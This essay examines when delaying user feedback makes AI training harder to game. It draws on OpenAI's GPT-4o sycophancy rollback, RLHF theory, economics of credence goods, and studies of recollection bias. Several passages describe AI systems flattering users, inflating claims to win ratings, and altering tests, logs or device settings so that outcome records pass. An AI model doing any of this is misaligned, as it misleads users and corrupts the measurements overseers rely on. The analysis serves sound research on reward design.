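# Delayed Feedback for AI Systems: Checkable Outcomes Compared with User Recollection

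## Why feedback on an AI system is delayed, and what can be rated later

Delayed feedback is a rating or measurement that an AI developer collects some time after the system has helped someone, when that person has had a chance to act on the help. Most feedback comes much sooner. A user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down after reading an answer, or a paid rater picks the better of two answers, before either has followed the advice. Because developers train the system on these reactions, it can score better by pleasing or misleading whoever gives the score. Collecting the score later is one proposed remedy. Whether it works depends a good deal on what the person has found out in the meantime, which varies with the kind of help. Some results leave a record that anyone can check, while others are known only from the person's own account.

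### Reward, and how ratings turn into it

In reinforcement learning, a developer lets a system try things, scores each attempt with a number called the reward, and adjusts the system so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The company gives the model a prompt, rates its responses against a set of reward signals, and updates the model toward the higher-rated ones. The signals include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them, though users may like an answer that is wrong.

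Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes its reward from people's judgments. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, break it into three steps. People first give feedback on samples of the system's behavior, often by comparing two conversations and choosing one. The usual mathematical assumption is that they choose the better one more reliably as the gap between the two widens:

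P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × (R(A) − R(B)))

Here R is the total value of a conversation to the person, β is how consistently the person's choices follow that value, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. With β set to 1, two conversations with equal R each get half the votes, while the better one gets 73% if its R is one point higher and 88% if it is two points higher. R covers only the events the rater sees, so when the rater sees only a conversation, R excludes anything that happens after it ends.

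Next, the developer fits a reward model, a program that learns from these choices to predict what people will prefer. Finally, the developer trains the assistant to score well with the reward model. If the raters are biased toward confident answers, the reward model learns that bias, and training then pushes the assistant toward confident answers.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT‑4o, then a model in ChatGPT, with an added reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after completing the release. In its early assessment, several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding this behavior in check, and the clicks had probably made things worse because they can favor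 agreeable answers. This is the company's own account of its mistake, not a controlled finding, but it shows that a developer decided it had relied on feedback given too early. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post on the rollback, attributes the problem to too much focus on "short-term feedback" and promises to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction.

By August, OpenAI had changed its wording, and its stated aim in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) was to measure "real-world usefulness over the long term". Long-term usefulness differs from long-term satisfaction, since a person can stay happy for years with advice that cost them money. OpenAI did not explain in either post how it would measure satisfaction or usefulness.

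### An early rating is partly a forecast

Suppose a student asks an assistant in July which laptop to buy. She needs a battery that will last through eight hours of lectures. The assistant recommends a model and tells her the battery runs for ten hours. She thanks it and gives the conversation five out of five.

Some of that five reflects things she has observed, such as a quick reply and a clear explanation. The rest is a guess about a laptop she has never used, and most of what she knows about its battery comes from the assistant. Liang and colleagues build their argument on this point. In many settings, they note, the value of an AI system's help lies in what happens after the user acts on it, so a rating at the end of the chat has to rest on a prediction. They call the predicted value the foresight value. Written as a sum over the possible states of the world, s, it is

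V(z) = Σ b(s | z) × EU(s, z)

where z is the person's state of mind after the conversation, b(s | z) is how likely she believes each state to be, and EU is the benefit she can expect if that state is the real one.

In rough numbers, a laptop that lasts the day is worth +1 to her, and one that dies early is worth −1. If the assistant had told her that the maker advertises ten hours but reviewers get about six, she might have put the chance of a full day at 30%, for an expected value of −0.4. After hearing "ten hours" with no caveat, she puts it at 90%, for an expected value of +0.8. The battery is the same in both versions, and the assistant's words changed only b.

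Advice is meant to affect what a person does next, but in an immediate rating it also affects the estimate of how her choice will turn out, which it should not. This makes the rating open to gaming, meaning that the reward can rise without a matching gain for the person the system is meant to serve. Gaming does not require an intention to deceive. If rosy answers score higher, training makes them more common. Liang and colleagues treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They propose replacing the person's belief with an estimate of the outcome that does not depend on what the assistant told her, and they tried this with simulated outcomes.

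Many immediate ratings avoid this problem. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that preference training works well where people can judge success on the spot, such as in following instructions, explaining something clearly and producing working code. The code example holds if the rater runs the code, but a rater who only reads it is still predicting whether it will work.

### Four ways to collect the feedback

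The student's five out of five is an **immediate rating**, a score given at the end of the interaction, before she knows the consequences. It measures both her reaction to the conversation and her forecast of the consequences.

Six weeks later, in August, the developer emails her to ask how helpful the assistant was. She has had the laptop for a month but has kept it plugged in on her desk, so she knows no more about the battery than she did in July. She remembers a pleasant exchange and gives the assistant a four. This is a **recollection rating**, a score given later from memory, without a record of the outcome. It measures what she remembers of the conversation, influenced by how she feels about the purchase in general.

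Lectures start in October, and the laptop dies at two in the afternoon every day for a week. If the developer now asks the user to rate the assistant's help, she gives it a two. This is an **outcome-informed rating**, given after the person has observed what happened or someone has shown her. It measures her judgment of the help in light of the result, and she might still be lenient because she loves the screen, or blame the assistant for a fault in the charger.

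The developer could also calculate the reward without asking for the user's opinion. With her permission, a program reads the laptop's battery log, finds five hours and forty minutes between full charge and shutdown, and applies a fixed rule that gives a reward of 1 for eight hours or more and 0 otherwise. The log is an **outcome record**, a measurement that does not depend on the user's opinion, and here it directly determines the reward. Because the log measures only battery life, the reward ignores price, weight and the feel of the keyboard unless somebody writes a rule for them. The log also has to be an independent record, one that the assistant cannot write, select or alter. An assistant that controls the laptop's settings might fail that condition.

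All three later methods take more effort than a click. Anderson and colleagues point out that ratings from a single session are easy to collect and train on, whereas delayed results are sparse, noisy and harder to trace to a particular earlier action. By October the student has installed new software, asked a friend about power settings and had a dozen more conversations with the assistant. Other buyers never reply to the email or share a log, so their outcomes are missing, and the system receives neither reward nor penalty for them.

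### Waiting is not the same as finding out

The passage of time and the arrival of evidence are different, though people who propose "long-term feedback" often confuse them. The woman in the laptop story learned nothing about the battery for six weeks, then found out about it in a few days. Evidence can also arrive almost immediately, as when a program runs tests on new code.

Liang and colleagues argue that a person's assessment of an outcome is harder to influence after she has experienced it, because she is less uncertain about it. By this reasoning, delay helps only if it gives her time to experience the outcome. If she has waited and experienced nothing relevant, she is still forecasting, and she remembers less clearly what the assistant told her.

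Designs for collecting later feedback do not always separate the two. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks for one rating just after a chatbot conversation and another when the user opens an email on the same topic with enough words in common. Tying the follow-up to an event is better than picking a date, and the eight people who used the extension attributed their changed ratings to checking results and piecing together what they had originally asked, rather than to time alone. But an email can arrive before the evidence does. In the paper's example, a traveler re-rates the chatbot's advice when her booking confirmation arrives, before she travels. For the student, the equivalent would be the order receipt. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that the email is a stand-in for a real event. They also measured no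 objective outcomes, so they could not separate better judgment from hindsight bias, the tendency to think a result was obvious once one knows it.

Anderson and colleagues propose following up with willing users days or weeks later, at first to evaluate systems and then, where the measures prove valid, to train them. They accept that such follow-ups can be biased and sparse. Here too, whether a follow-up produces a recollection rating or an outcome-informed rating depends on what the user has seen by the day it arrives.

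The claim under test is that waiting makes the reward harder to game when evidence arrives during the wait and the score takes account of it, but may make it easier to game when the user has only memory to go on. This is because people probably forget details before they forget impressions. By August the student may no longer recall whether the assistant promised ten hours or "up to" ten, but she remembers that it was friendly and seemed knowledgeable, and training on her August score would favor assistants that leave that impression. If the claim is right, whether waiting helps depends largely on whether the consequences are checkable or subjective.

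Delayed feedback might not help even when the result can be checked, because a system might find a way to influence the result or the record of it. Delay might also help without any evidence, if the effect of flattery wears off overnight.

### Which consequences anyone can check

| Group | Examples | What settles the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable at once | Whether code passes its tests; whether a quotation appears in the document the assistant cites | Running the tests; opening the document |
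| Checkable after a delay | Whether a forecast about an election came true; whether a laptop battery lasts a day of lectures | The official result; a battery log |
| Checkable only against a comparison case | Money saved by switching energy supplier; better lung function after advice on using an inhaler | Bills or lung readings, plus an estimate of what would have happened without the advice |
| Purely subjective | Feeling understood; regret about a decision | The person's own report |

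One piece of help can have consequences in all of the groups. The student can check at once whether the laptop's price is within her budget, but she can't check the battery until October. Whether the assistant saved her money depends on what she would have bought without its help. She is the one to say whether she enjoys using the laptop.

Accurate records make it easy to overlook what would have happened without the system's help. A household's energy bills may fall by $300 after it follows an assistant's advice, but if prices fell for everybody, the advice may have saved nothing. The saving is the difference between what the household paid and what it would otherwise have paid, and nobody observes the second figure. The standard way to estimate it is a randomized controlled trial, in which researchers decide by chance who gets the help and then compare the groups. Mitchell, Agarwal and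 colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, want researchers to treat a chatbot this way, as an intervention with measurable effects on people. They warn that participants drop out of long trials and may behave differently when they know that researchers are logging their conversations. A trial also gives the average effect over a group, while training of the kind OpenAI describes needs a reward score for each response.

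When an outcome is purely subjective, even a perfect trial has to measure it with a questionnaire. Mitchell and colleagues describe self-report as the main source of understanding about mental states that nobody else can observe, and psychologists have validated scales for loneliness and well-being on large populations. A validated scale makes different people's answers comparable, but those answers are still not an outcome record, because a system can raise the score by persuading someone to tick a higher box.

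Some popular goals for long-term training span these groups. Anderson and colleagues would like systems to serve outcomes that include reduced regret, sustained progress toward goals and more accurate beliefs. Developers can check many beliefs against the facts. They can also measure progress toward a savings goal from a bank balance, but they need a comparison case to attribute that progress to the assistant. They can assess regret only by asking the person, no matter how long they wait.

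## When waiting reduces gaming and when it increases it

While a developer waits for feedback, evidence may reach the person who gives the score, the system may gain or lose influence over what that person believes, and the evidence may stop reflecting the benefit it is meant to measure. The small model below combines these changes. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a result from the literature.

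### A model of the gain from gaming

Suppose a developer collects a score after a delay t. An outcome record fixes a share v of that score, from 0 for none of it to 1 for all of it, and the user's belief fixes the rest. Let b be the distortion the system can induce in her belief, in points of score. Let g be the gap, also in points, that the system can open between the record and the real benefit, as when a program passes its tests but fails at the job. The most the system can gain by gaming is then

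G = (1 − v)b + vg

All three quantities can change with t. Writing v′, b′ and g′ for their rates of change, the rate of change of G is −v′(b − g) + (1 − v)b′ + vg′. So G falls with time when

v′(b − g) > (1 − v)b′ + vg′

The left side is the benefit of evidence arriving, which is positive only if the user's belief is easier to distort than the record. The right side is what the system gains during the wait through more influence over her belief or the record.

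A user asks an assistant for a program and rates it at the end of the chat, after one quick test. If v is 0.1, b is 1.0 and g is 0.2, then G is 0.92. Eight weeks later, she has used the program at work every day, and its run logs determine nine-tenths of her score, so v is 0.9. Her belief has become a little easier to distort, raising b to 1.2, because she has kept hearing the assistant's account of how well the project is going. The logs are as hard to manipulate as before, so g is still 0.2. G is now 0.30. If v and b change evenly over the eight weeks, then at the start the added evidence lowers the gain from gaming by 0.08 a week, while the assistant's growing influence raises it by about 0.02.

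These guesses could be far off without changing the direction of the effect. With b at 1.2 and g at 0.2, waiting lowers G as long as the record eventually determines more than 28% of the score. But if she never runs the program again, v stays at 0.1 and G rises to 1.10, which puts her in the same position as the student in August.

If the assistant can edit the tests or delete the error logs, so that g reaches 1.3 by the later date, G rises to 1.29. That is worse than asking her on the first day, and slightly worse than the 1.2 from asking her eight weeks later and ignoring the logs. The developer would have done better not to wait if g is above about 0.89.

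For a purely subjective outcome, such as whether she felt understood, v is 0 at every date and G equals b. b might start at 1.0, then rise to 1.5 if she talks to the assistant every evening and its influence grows, or drop to 0.4 if she stops using it and the influence fades.

| Case | v | b | g | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, rated at the end of the chat | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.92 |
| Code, eight weeks later, sound record | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
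| Code, eight weeks later, user has only memory | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.10 |
| Code, eight weeks later, record the assistant can alter | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.29 |
| Feeling understood, rated at the end of the chat | 0 | 1.0 | – | 1.00 |
| Feeling understood, later, after daily contact | 0 | 1.5 | – | 1.50 |
| Feeling understood, later, after no contact | 0 | 0.4 | – | 0.40 |

Whether an outcome is checkable or subjective limits how far v can rise, but contact during the wait and control of the record also matter, and either can reverse the result. A checkable outcome got worse with time in two of the rows, and a subjective one got better in one.

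The model leaves some things out. A user who sees a bad record may start to doubt everything else the assistant told her, which would shrink b and make waiting more useful than the formula predicts. A persuasive assistant might talk her out of taking the record seriously, which would lower v. G is the gain available to a system, but the system may not learn to obtain it during training.

### Contact during the wait

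A developer can do something about b even where no record exists. It depends on whether the assistant talks to the user between the help and the score, and especially on whether it talks to her about the result. When the student's laptop dies at two in the afternoon, she may well ask the same assistant why. If it tells her that all batteries disappoint in the first month, her later rating will partly reflect the assistant's interpretation of what she saw.

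The remedy is hard to apply to a commercial product because people who find an assistant useful keep using it, and no company will ask customers to stop for a month to get a cleaner rating. A company could instead send the follow-up through a separate channel and ask the question before the user next discusses the result with the assistant. It could also compare people who kept using the assistant with people who stopped, but that comparison is weak because those who stopped may have been less happy to begin with. The drop to 0.4 in the table assumes that influence fades when contact ends, which is plausible if the assistant gave the user a passing compliment, but less so if it changed how they see their marriage.

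### Qualities that a buyer discovers late

Economists studied a similar problem long before chatbots, in which a buyer learns whether a seller's claim is true only after paying, if at all. *Advertising as Information* (Nelson, 1974) uses a distinction Nelson drew in 1970 between search qualities and experience qualities. A buyer can determine a product's search qualities, such as the style of a dress, by inspecting it before buying, but can determine its experience qualities, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, only after buying it.

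Sellers can profit from exaggerating even search qualities. A shopper who has traveled across town for a dress may buy it even if it is slightly worse than advertised, because going elsewhere means another trip. Nelson argues that exaggeration is profitable only up to the cost of the journey. A user who would have to search a forty-page document to check a quotation is in a similar position, so being able to check immediately does not make b zero.

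With experience qualities, the buyer's main power is to refuse to buy again. Nelson argues that this is enough to keep a claim honest if believing the claim does not raise the profit from first sales, or if the producer can make the claim true at no extra cost. For example, buyers can trust the claim that Pepto-Bismol treats upset stomachs, since a firm that attracts people with upset stomachs might as well sell them a stomach remedy. Buyers learn nothing from the claim that it is the "most soothing", because the producer of even the least soothing remedy would have a reason to say the same.

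An immediate rating rewards the assistant for the first sale. When the assistant told the student that her battery would run for ten hours, her belief raised the score on the spot. If no laptop in her budget runs that long, the assistant also could not make the claim true without giving something up, so neither of Nelson's conditions holds. She also won't be back for another laptop next week, the way she might be for tuna. An outcome-informed rating gives the developer a substitute for the missing repeat purchase, but only to the extent that it replaces the immediate rating. If the early score still makes up half the reward, the assistant still gets half of what it would otherwise gain by exaggerating.

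### When the buyer never finds out

Some qualities remain hidden after the purchase. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, named such goods credence goods, and car repair is a standard example. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, restate the two conditions that create the problem. The customer lacks the expertise to know what she needs, and it is cheaper for one firm to both diagnose and fix the fault. Afterwards she can usually tell whether the repair was sufficient, because the car runs, but not whether it was necessary. Sellers therefore tend to prescribe more than the fault requires.

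Chiu and Karni then model two competing service stations whose customers can seek a second opinion, which takes time and trouble. They assume that customers refuse to pay unless the prescribed service fixes the problem, so every customer in the model can reliably check the outcome. Even so, they prove that no equilibrium is free of fraud, and that the amount of fraud depends on the length of each station's queue.

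Chiu and Karni do not offer this as a general model of credence goods, and other assumptions give other results. They report that Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, found conditions under which competition removes the fraud, including that customers are alike and can verify which service they received. The field evidence that Chiu and Karni collect suggests that expertise protects people. In the Swiss canton of Ticino, the general population had a third more operations than doctors and their relatives did. Taxi drivers in Athens took passengers who seemed not to know the city on longer detours.

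The student's battery log also can't show what would have happened if she had bought a different machine. Suppose the assistant recommends a $2,000 workstation and the battery lasts nine hours. Under the rule of one point for eight hours or more, the assistant earns full reward. A $700 laptop would also have lasted the day, but she never bought it, so no log of it exists. Here v is 1 and nobody has tampered with anything, but g is still large. Waiting until she graduates would not provide the comparison the developer needs, which might come from other students with similar needs who bought the cheaper machine.

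Credence goods are easy to confuse with purely subjective outcomes, but only credence goods can be checked by an outside expert. A user's own rating is weak evidence of whether a repair was necessary, which an independent mechanic could establish. Her rating is the only direct evidence of whether she felt understood, and no expert can overrule her about that. A developer can therefore raise v for a credence good by bringing in an outside judge, but for feeling understood it can only try to keep b down.

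### When the record covers only part of the job

A record can also leave out part of what the user wants, as the battery log does. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the classic treatment of this problem for employees. When a worker divides effort among several tasks and the employer can measure some better than others, tying pay closely to a measured task draws effort away from the rest. A teacher whose salary depends on test scores has reason to drill for the test and spend less time encouraging curiosity or good conduct.

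Holmstrom and Milgrom say their model can explain why many firms pay a fixed salary when a bonus would seem to get more work out of people, even where good, objective measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives. A bonus tied to an accurate measure can still do harm because of what the measure leaves out.

Training an AI system on a record creates the same pressure, and the shape of the reward affects how strong it is. Suppose the developer gives one point for each hour of battery life. A three-kilogram laptop that runs for eleven hours scores higher than a light one that runs for eight and a half, though the student has to carry it to lectures. If the reward depends only on meeting a threshold that both laptops pass, they score the same, and the reward no longer favors recommending the heavy one. But a threshold also stops rewarding further improvements that some users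 would want.

In the model, this means g may not stay at 0.2 once training starts. When the record makes up 90% of the score instead of 10%, exploiting any given gap between the record and the benefit raises the score nine times as much, so training is more likely to find that gap. A developer could respond as the employer does, by keeping the incentive weak. Anderson and colleagues propose a somewhat similar precaution: using delayed measures only for evaluation at first, and for training once they have proved valid. If the record isn't used in training, the system has no incentive to exploit it, though developers who choose between versions by that record restore some of the incentive.

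### Keeping the record independent

A good measure also has to be independent of the rewarded system, which means the system doesn't write, select or alter the record. Each part of that condition guards against a different weakness. An assistant writes the record if it composes the monthly summary of how much time it has saved the user. It selects the record if it chooses which week of battery logs to submit. It alters the record if it edits the log, or if it dims the student's screen until the battery lasts eight hours and she can't read her notes. With the dimmed screen, the logged hours would be real, so a developer has to check what the system can do to the thing measured as well as to the log.

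Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026) tested a version of this condition experimentally in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*. They studied AI search services that write an answer and cite web pages for it. Site owners rewrite their pages to attract citations, and the service tries to tell better pages from exaggerated ones. Xu and colleagues simulated this contest over five rounds, with five candidate pages for each query. When the service used a common defense, which warns the answering model about suspicious pages, the rewrites grew more inventive from round to round. A page about the video game *ARK* ended up with the phrase "over 100 unique dinosaurs", which the original page did not support.

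Their alternative keeps a penalty for suspicious rewriting and adds a credit for checkable facts. For a page about earbuds, the battery life, the sweat resistance and the weight of each bud all earn credit if the original page supports them and the rewrite makes them easier to find. "Industry-leading" earns nothing. The service computes

suspicion after credit = suspicion before credit − λ × min(cap, credit per fact × number of facts)

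where λ sets the strength of the reward and the cap limits how much one page can collect. It then puts the less suspicious pages earlier in the material the model reads.

Xu and colleagues score each defense by adding the percentage of the rewritten pages' visibility that it removes to the percentage change in the pages' exposure from before any rewriting. On shopping queries with the main answering model, the new rule scored 14.4 and 2.2, for a total of 16.6. Warnings alone totaled 0.7. Deleting suspicious pages removed far more of the manipulation, scoring 50.2, but reduced the sites' exposure by 50.8, for a total of −0.6. The new rule had the highest total in all nine combinations of query set and answering model. That ranking depends on how much a service values the sites' exposure. Deletion would be better for a service that put more than about 60% of the weight on suppressing manipulation.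 The gains in quality were small. An AI judge scored the rewritten pages at 0.82 for factuality under the new rule, compared with 0.78 with warnings alone.

Xu and colleagues then varied the evidence used for checking. In one condition, the service compared each rewrite with the original page. In the other, the site owner also created an outside "support page" to back up its invented claims, and the service checked against that page. The site owner's credit almost disappeared instead of increasing, but the penalty for fabrication also weakened, and a substantial share of the unsupported claims went undetected. So a record made by the rewarded party can hide faults without earning that party more credit, and a developer who watches only for suspiciously high scores could miss it.

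In another test, with the penalty removed and the credit kept, the total turned negative because site owners collected the credit while continuing to manipulate. Telling the site owner the exact rule lowered the total, but it stayed well above the total for warnings alone because adding checkable facts was still the most profitable way to exploit the rule.

The experiment involved no waiting, since the check was available at once. The site owners were simulated, and small models from 2024 and 2025 did the answering and checking. The results provide evidence about g but little about v or b. The original page is also not a fully independent record, because it too belongs to the site owner. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their rule measures whether the earlier version supports a claim, not whether the claim is true, so an error already in that version can earn credit. A site owner could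 plant a false claim first and draw attention to it later. For delayed feedback, the safer baseline is one that someone else recorded before the system could gain anything by changing it.

### What waiting costs

Even with an independent record, a developer may measure outcomes less precisely by waiting. Suppose 1,000 students rate a laptop recommendation in July and 50 of them answer a follow-up in October. If individual July scores typically vary by about one point around their average, the July average has a standard error, a measure of sampling noise, of 0.03 points. October scores probably vary more, because students' chargers, software and lecture timetables differ. If they vary by two points, the October average has a standard error of 0.28 points, and the developer would need 4,000 answers to match July's precision. With 50 October answers for each of two versions of the assistant,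 the developer could reliably detect only differences of about 1.1 points or more.

That does not make the July scores better, because their precise average includes whatever the assistant's optimism added, and collecting a million more scores would not remove it. Collecting more October answers would reduce their noise. The noisier October score is preferable only when the distortion it removes is large. The 50 users who reply may also differ from the 950 who don't, and a system that can affect who replies has another way to raise its score.

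The developer also has to decide which action earned the reward. If it divides one point equally among the student's first conversation and the dozen that followed, the one in which the assistant chose the laptop gets about 0.08. If it gives each conversation the full point, it rewards twelve that may have had nothing to do with the battery. Linking the follow-up to a particular recommendation helps, but a bad power setting suggested in September can still lower the score for good advice given in July. Randomly assigning users to different versions of the assistant would show which version led to longer battery life on average, but not which of its thousands of answers to reinforce.

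Delayed scores also describe an old system. A developer that updates its assistant every month will receive October's results for a version it has replaced several times, and the newer version may have different faults. Waiting has no benefit for qualities the user can judge immediately, so a developer can keep the immediate rating for those and use the October email only to ask about the battery.

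## What people remember of help they received, compared with the record

When the student gets a follow-up email in August, she may not accurately remember how much the assistant helped. Researchers have compared such memories with records from a study-skills course, a program for boys in the 1930s and a trial of AI coding tools. In all three, people remembered a benefit that the records did not support. Nobody used their answers to train the helper, so these cases show how inaccurate recollection can be even when nothing is trying to exploit it.

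### Students who remembered starting out worse

Conway and Ross (1984), in *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had*, studied students who wanted to take a study-skills course. They randomly assigned the students to the course or a waiting list, and everyone rated their own study skills at the start. When the course ended, they asked both groups to recall those first ratings. Students who had taken the course remembered rating themselves lower than they had. Students on the waiting list made no consistent error.

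The course did not improve grades, but students who took it reported more improvement and expected better exam results than students on the waiting list did. Six months later, they remembered their grades for that term as higher than they were. Their accounts conflicted with two records, the official grades and a questionnaire they had filled in themselves.

Ross later developed an explanation in terms of people's theories about how they change. Someone who can't retrieve an old judgment starts from how she sees herself now and works backward:

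remembered start = present rating − change she believes took place

Suppose a student rates her study skills five out of ten both before and after a study skills course. She believes such a course is worth about two points, so she concludes that she must have started at three, and she reports an improvement that her ratings don't show. A user asked months later how much an AI assistant had improved her writing would estimate her starting point in the same way. Asking her to rate her writing at the outset, and keeping the answer, would at least give the developer a recorded starting point.

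Some evaluators ask for the "before" rating afterward, a method called the retrospective pretest, because they argue that beginners know too little to rate themselves. A student who has never heard of spacing out her revision might give herself a seven, then take a good course and realize she had deserved a four. Her later rating would be more accurate. This argument doesn't apply to the students in Conway and Ross's experiment, who were trying to recall what they had written rather than reassess themselves, and whose grades had not improved. The method's accuracy also depends on how the evaluator asks the questions. Nimon, Zigarmi and Allen (2011) found that the most biased measures of a program's effectiveness came from a single survey afterward with the "then" and "now" questions side by side, which is also the easiest format to use in a follow-up email.

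A more recent evaluation, *Learning to Learn*, found a similar pattern after a workshop for first-year medical students. Their retrospective before-and-after ratings rose significantly, but their scores on a standard study-skills scale did not. The evaluators suggest that study habits tend to decline during medical school, which might have hidden a gain. The results would also look like this if students remembered their starting point as lower than it was. Neither measure is an exam result, so this is weaker evidence than the 1984 experiment.

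People can also underrate what they have gained. In *Helpers' Self-Assessment Biases Before and after Helping Skills Training*, novice helpers improved on objective measures after training, but their self-ratings didn't show it. They also rated the quality of their sessions lower than the people they helped did. Perhaps the training had raised their standards. If so, an AI tutor trained on students' self-ratings would get little reward for teaching them to notice their mistakes, and could get more by leaving them pleased with themselves.

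### Thirty years after the counselors left

In the 1930s Richard Cabot, a physician at Harvard, started the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study to see whether a steady adult friend could keep boys out of trouble. *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) describes how it worked. Psychologists paired 650 boys from working-class parts of two Massachusetts cities, matching them on 142 characteristics such as physical health and discipline at home. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair got a counselor. The counselors visited about twice a month, for five and a half years on average. They tutored the boys, took them on trips, encouraged them to go to summer camp and church, and advised their families. The other boys got no special services. Wartime shortages cut the study to 253 pairs in 1942.

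McCord (1978), in *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects*, compared what the treated men thought of the program with what had become of them. Their own evaluations suggested that it had helped. But McCord also traced the treated men and the control group through the records of courts, mental hospitals and alcohol treatment centers, and found that the treated men had done worse. According to Welsh and colleagues' summary of the findings, the treated men were significantly more likely to have committed two or more crimes, to show symptoms of alcoholism or mental illness, to have high blood pressure or heart trouble, and to have died before 35. They also worked in less prestigious occupations.

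McCord also found lower job satisfaction among them, which only the men themselves could report. Comparing the two groups' answers about their present jobs therefore showed a difference that asking about the program did not. This is a reason for a developer to ask users how things are going now and make the comparison itself, rather than asking them how much the assistant helped.

A treated man had no way to make that comparison. Even if he remembered the visits perfectly after thirty years, he could not know how his life would have turned out without a counselor. He might have been right that the program helped him, since a program that does harm on average can still help some people. He may also have valued a kindness that no court or hospital would have recorded. The students made a different kind of mistake, because they misreported something they had once written down.

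The favorable opinions also came from only some of the men. By January 1979 McCord had located 98% of the 506 men, but just 347 answered a questionnaire or gave an interview. Men with a low opinion of the program may have been less likely to respond.

The findings also depended on when researchers checked the records. Assessments in 1948 and 1956 found no effect on crime. Welsh and colleagues later searched for deaths up to the end of 2017, 72 years after the program closed. By then 231 of the treated men and 215 of the untreated men had died, but the researchers had lost track of 13 untreated men and 5 treated men. In the 235 pairs where they could trace both men, 220 treated and 210 untreated men had died. The ratio of the two death rates (the relative risk) was 1.05, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.99 to 1.11. The researchers found no significant difference in early deaths, causes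 of death or age at death, and concluded that the excess mortality seen in middle age had not persisted.

A modest effect on survival is still possible, since treated men died at 1.18 times the rate of untreated men over the whole period, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.41. The new search does not change McCord's findings on crime, because it covered only the age and cause of death, as Northeastern University noted in its account. None of the four assessments found the benefit that the men reported.

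### Developers who felt faster than they were

The men in Massachusetts could not have known how their lives would have gone without the help. Software developers who do some tasks with AI and others without it have a much better chance of judging how it affects their work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested whether developers judge this correctly. They ran the study at METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do.

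Sixteen developers took part, with an average of five years' experience on the large open-source projects they were contributing to. They listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, which took about two hours each. They first forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip for each task then decided whether they could use AI, which was allowed for 136 tasks and ruled out for 110. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models of early 2025. They logged their own time and usually recorded their screens.

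Becker and colleagues define the effect of AI as

S = (expected time with AI allowed ÷ expected time without AI) − 1

so a negative S means that AI saved time. Beforehand the developers forecast an S of −24%. After the study, they put it at −20%. The measured figure was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they had expected to need 76 minutes with it and afterward believed they had needed 80, while the logs imply 119. Outside forecasters did worse still. A group of 34 economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

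The developers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. They misjudged only how AI changed the time a task took.

This complicates Liang and colleagues' view that experiencing an outcome makes a person's assessment of it harder to distort. These developers had experienced the outcome for hours in both conditions, but their average estimate moved by 4 percentage points when it needed to move by 43. Each developer did about 15 tasks of varying difficulty, which made a slowdown of about 20 minutes on a two-hour task hard to notice. Their own time logs contained the evidence, but they estimated from memory, so their estimates were in effect recollection ratings. To get outcome-informed ratings, somebody would have had to add up the logs and show the developers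 the two averages.

The logs also have a weakness, since the developers wrote them. But if faith in AI had biased the entries, the AI tasks should have looked shorter, and they came out longer. Becker and colleagues also labeled 128 screen recordings by hand, covering 29% of the hours worked. For their analysis of how developers spent their time, they excluded recordings that differed from the logged time by more than 20%. Other ways of measuring the outcome gave a similar slowdown. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The raw averages differ by 34%, but adjusting for the AI tasks having been slightly harder to begin with reduces the difference to 19%.

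### How the second trial lost part of its record

The slowdown applies to early-2025 tools used by people who knew their projects very well, not to what AI does for developers today. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, but by February 2026 it no longer trusted the data because the tasks on which AI helped most were dropping out (METR, 2026). The trial covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, 10 of them from the first study. AI changed the time taken by an estimated −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (interval −15% to +9%). Because of the missing tasks, METR thinks the real time savings were probably larger.

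Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably deterred others. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take him 20.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would save one hour on each of six tasks and eight hours on each of the other four, for a total saving of 38%. If she leaves those four out of the trial, the measured saving is 10%, about a quarter of the saving across all ten tasks, even though every entry in the log is correct.

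The time entries also became less reliable. Some developers had begun to use agents, AI tools that carry out long jobs on their own, and worked on something else while the agent ran. The time they logged then depended on their judgment of which minutes to count. Suppose a fix takes 45 minutes by hand, but with an agent it takes 20 minutes of the developer's attention and 40 minutes of waiting, which she spends on another project. If she logs only the 20 minutes, the task appears to take 56% less time with AI, but if she logs the full hour, it appears to take 33% more.

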